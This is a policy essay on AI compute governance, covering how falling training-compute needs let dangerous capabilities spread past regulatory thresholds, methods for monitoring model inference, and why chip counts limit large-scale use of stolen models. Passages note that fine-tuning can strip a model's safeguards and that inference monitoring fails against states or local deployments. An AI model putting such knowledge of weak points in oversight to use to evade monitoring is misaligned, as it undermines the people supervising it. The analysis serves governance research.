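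In one thought experiment, a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each have a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new capability first. The medium-sized company reaches it later, and the individual later still, by which time the large company has moved on to something better. In practice, the leaders also increase their budgets and keep some of their best methods secret, so their advantage may grow.

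The delay depends on how much less compute the follower has. If a developer's compute stays at a fraction 1/R of what the leader first used, and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then

delay in years = log R ÷ log g.

At the rate of efficiency gains Ho and colleagues found in 2024, a developer with a thousandth of the compute used for a particular achievement would match it after 6.6 years. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, it would take three years. If chips also became cheaper, a developer with a fixed budget could buy more of them and catch up sooner.

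The argument of Pilz and colleagues holds up fairly well for governing the frontier. Regulators tracking the newest and least understood abilities can keep watching the developers with the most compute, and can raise their threshold as training runs grow. The argument fails where extra performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader in that task can barely improve and everyone else catches up. The argument is also weaker when methods differ greatly between companies, or when progress comes from better data instead of larger runs. Epoch AI observed that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. A regulator that waited for a larger run would have missed that progress, although it might still have been watching the right companies.

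The same argument is discouraging for efforts to keep a fixed dangerous capability out of wide reach. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The compute needed to train a model with the same ability would fall to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after 4.4 years at the 2024 rate, or two years at the tenfold rate. After about nine years or four, respectively, it would fall below 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty requires no monitoring. Lowering the limits would delay this further, but each reduction would subject many more chip owners to the rules. If the developer publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, there may be no delay at all.

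Pilz and colleagues therefore think controlling compute is valuable mainly because it delays the spread of a dangerous ability after it first appears. During that delay, governments could, for example, tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order, and leading developers could use their better models to find and fix software flaws. But the delay may be too short to build a defence. Pilz and colleagues also warn that biology may favour attackers so strongly that even a much better model cannot find a cure for what a weaker one helped design.

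### Governing the use of models

If dangerous models require less and less training, governments may have to pay more attention to how people run them. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 methods of monitoring, checking or restricting inference, such as checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The earlier paper on hardware rated methods for governing chips in a similar way. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 methods. A second person independently rated seven of them and gave the same rating for five.

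That readiness depends on a cooperative provider and a user without great resources. Ansari judged none of the methods adequate against a state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform that serves it may survive. The ratings also apply to large commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging control over people who download a model and run it on their own machines. Even for cloud companies, inference is harder to supervise than training. A customer training a large model is easy to identify and uses thousands of chips for weeks, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Reading those requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy than supervising training.

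Pilz and colleagues point out that compute limits the use of models as well as their training, because the number of chips determines how many copies can run. If each copy takes 30 chips, a group that has stolen a leading model and owns 30 chips can run one copy, while a company with 30,000 chips can run a thousand. Large-scale use therefore still needs the kind of cluster that officials can find and cloud companies can disconnect. This argument is strong for harms that require a great deal of work, such as monitoring a whole population or replacing thousands of researchers, but weak for harms that require only a few good answers. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working attacks on software at an average cost of about $24 each, which almost any criminal could afford.

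The number of chips needed for a given amount of use is also falling. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, also cited by Scher, found that the price of a given level of performance on tests had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for roughly a threefold fall a year. If only the gains from algorithms continued for four years, the 30 chips that run one copy of a model today could run about 80 copies of an equally capable one.
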